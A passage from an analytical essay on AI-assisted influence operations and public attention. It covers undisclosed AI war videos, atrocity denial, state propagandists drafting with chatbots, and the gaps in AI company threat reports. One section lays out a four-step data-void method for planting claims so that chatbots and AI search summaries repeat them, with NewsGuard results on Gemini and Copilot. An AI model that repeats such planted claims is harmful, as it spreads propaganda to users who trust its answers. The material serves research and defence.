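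Some of the people who posted these videos wanted money. X pays popular accounts a share of its revenue. In early March it announced that it would stop these payments for 90 days to anyone who posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without labelling them (Free Malaysia Today, *X suspends revenue sharing for undisclosed AI war videos*, 2026). It would permanently remove repeat offenders from the revenue-sharing programme. 404 Media pointed out that the accounts could still share the videos. The rule therefore gives people who post for money a reason to stop, but does little to deter a government that doesn't need the payments.

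Profit-seekers and governments probably affect attention differently. Someone who earns money from views should choose whichever crisis is already popular, which will tend to make it more dominant. A government may want to promote a subject that few people care about, or to hide one that many do. It can be hard to tell who is behind an account. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe accounts that argued both for and against China while using the methods of Sneer Review, a probably Chinese operation. They infer that a company was working for several clients at once. OpenAI likewise thought Bogus Bylines looked like a campaign for hire but could not identify the contractor.

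Governments also post generated videos under their own names. *Behind gunfire and bloodshed* (2026), published by Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in criticising Washington, describes White House posts that combined footage of airstrikes with popular video effects. These posts aren't covert operations, because they don't hide their source, but they start with a huge audience, which most covert operations lack.

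Generated images may also let people dismiss real ones. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) argues that generative AI lets every side in a war replace "documented reality" with "permanent doubt". The paper begins with the American strikes that hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026. Such doubt could reduce attention to an atrocity, without anyone flooding the topic, if readers who can't tell what happened read about something else. It could also increase attention, because an argument over whether a video is genuine gives journalists a new reason to cover the event. Researchers could test the effect on readers by telling a randomly chosen group that the images of an attack are in dispute, then measuring whether they choose to read more about it.

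### Propaganda in search results and chatbot answers

An influence operation can also reach people through chatbots and AI search summaries that repeat its claims. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. It was probably AI-generated, and Graphika and other researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblower videos. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that had posted it. The next morning, Google's Gemini, its AI Overview search summaries and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim in tests by NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods.

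In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, explains this as a data void. A data void is a subject on which reliable information doesn't exist yet or is hard to find. It lets an operation influence answers in a few steps:

1. The operation invents a claim that nobody has made before.
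2. It publishes the claim in enough places for search tools to find it.
3. Someone asks a chatbot about the claim before journalists have checked it.
4. The chatbot finds mostly the operation's material and repeats it.

The effect depends on how much other material exists. Ten planted pages would make up 1% of what a search tool could find on a subject with 990 reliable pages, but 83% on a subject with only two. These figures are only illustrative, because search tools don't pick pages at random, but they show why a new accusation is an easier target than the war in Ukraine. A drought or famine that few newsrooms cover could also be an easy target, and for much longer than a day.

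Operators don't necessarily plan to influence chatbots' answers. Brandt thinks it is unclear whether Storm-1516 targeted chatbots or just benefited from them. Other operations have published enough to affect the answers, whether or not they intended to. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, tested ten leading AI tools on false claims from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network and found that the tools repeated the claims 33% of the time. That rate applies to questions about the network's false claims, not to all questions about Russia, and companies have changed their models since.

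Both results concern the answers people get, not the subjects they ask about. NewsGuard's testers asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. A real user who asked that question had probably already seen the video or heard about it. The chatbot could make the claim more credible to that person, but something else had brought it to their attention.

Chatbot answers could still affect attention in two ways. First, when someone asks a chatbot what is happening in the world, the answer can include only some crises, and an operation that got a topic into the chatbot's sources could influence which ones appear. In the eight-week chatbot experiment by Velez and colleagues, many more users came across the topic of basic income after the researchers changed the homepage and the news digest. Second, a person who asks about a famine and is falsely told that the reports are exaggerated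 may never ask again.

Researchers could test the first possibility cheaply by asking several chatbots the same open question every day, such as which crises matter most, and checking whether the answers change after an operation floods the web with a topic. They would also need to compare the results with news coverage, since a chatbot should mention Iran more often when a war starts there. Until then, the Talarico case is good evidence that propaganda can change what chatbots say about a topic, but very weak evidence that it can change which topics they raise.

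### How much AI has added

Some people think AI has increased both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns by doing work that used to need skilled staff. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) describes Iranian state propagandists who used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. It also describes a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, who used Claude to produce large numbers of articles. Whether these campaigns influence public opinion remains an open question.

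Bogus Bylines is the best example of AI improving the quality of an operation's output. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the operators write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that an Iranian operation would have struggled to do this a few years earlier. If AI makes it easier to get past editors, it helps with pick-up, where most earlier operations failed, as well as production. Future operations may be more ambitious. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy discuss leaked papers from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that claimed to use AI to profile people and write messages tailored to them, much as the theory of AI swarms predicts. As of November 2025, they had seen no compelling evidence that such a campaign had been run.

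Sceptics can reply that the most successful parts of these operations hardly needed AI. Dark Clark's best hoax was an email to schools, and its research centre employed people. OpenAI thought that the October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Two years earlier, Michigan Public (2024) quoted Ben Nimmo, an investigator at the company, as saying that AI increases volume and improves translation but doesn't solve the main problem of distribution, which is getting content in front of people in a credible way. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, similarly judged that any impact from AI during the 2024 elections had been "modest and limited in scope".

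The evidence so far favours the sceptics on whether AI-scaled influence operations can change which crises people notice. AI most reduced the effort of writing posts and comments, but that work achieved the least, and the operations that got into the news used far fewer pieces of content. The sceptical view is weaker as a forecast. AI improved in the two years between Nimmo's remark and Bogus Bylines, and pitching articles to editors is the kind of distribution work that seemed hard to automate. An operation with a hundred invented journalists instead of seven would need little extra labour, though editors might become more suspicious once they knew about the first seven.

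### What company reports leave out

Much of this evidence comes from AI companies, each of which sees only part of an operation. OpenAI saw the prompts behind the Burke Institute's social media posts. After OpenAI shared its findings, Meta reported that the operators had also tried to place fabricated research papers on real academic sites. Brandt describes both discoveries in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* and argues that AI companies should publish such reports regularly because they notice things that social media platforms and governments miss.

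Operators can also use models from several companies at once. According to Lautman, the research group INPACT found invoices for both ChatGPT and Claude connected to Politology, a Russian influence network active in Africa and Latin America. OpenAI found hints that Politology was behind Dark Clark, but could not confirm it. An operation that runs an openly available model on its own computers would leave no prompts for an AI company to find.

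The cases that become public are therefore unlikely to be typical. Companies and researchers are most likely to catch operators who leave prompts in headlines or use an American chatbot to write reports to their bosses in Russian. A careful operation could be larger and more effective than anything in the table above, or just as ineffective, because it would still have to attract an audience.

Dark Clark's internal reports gave OpenAI unusually direct evidence of what the operators thought they had achieved, but that evidence is unreliable too, because the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. According to Lautman, they also claimed credit for a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Investigators had earlier linked that story to Politology. OpenAI could confirm that the articles about the Peruvian schools existed,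 but counting articles doesn't reveal how many people read them.

OpenAI concluded from the 30 operations it exposed over two and a half years that those that got into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This fits the evidence on the Internet Research Agency. But if the company judged reach by the Breakout Scale, the pattern is partly a result of the scale, which gives high ratings to operations that get into the press or draw a response from a public figure. A better comparison would use the number of people who saw each operation's material. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in concluding that its product added little to these campaigns, although Graphika, which doesn't sell chatbots, found much the same thing.

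Exposing an operation can give it more attention than it attracted on its own, as may have happened with the Internet Research Agency. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts, probably from China. OpenAI's accompanying *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) shows that one group posted an AI-edited picture of a data centre and invented Americans to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. PC Gamer covered the operation in *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT*, with a headline saying it had "achieved basically nothing". Many PC Gamer readers had probably never seen the operation's posts but were now reading about opposition to data centres.

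An influence operation may affect attention differently from belief. When Latin American officials denied Dark Clark's forgeries, they may have corrected the record but also kept the story in the news longer. This is a setback for operators who want to change minds, but it could count as a success for those who only want journalists and officials to spend a week on their subject instead of another.
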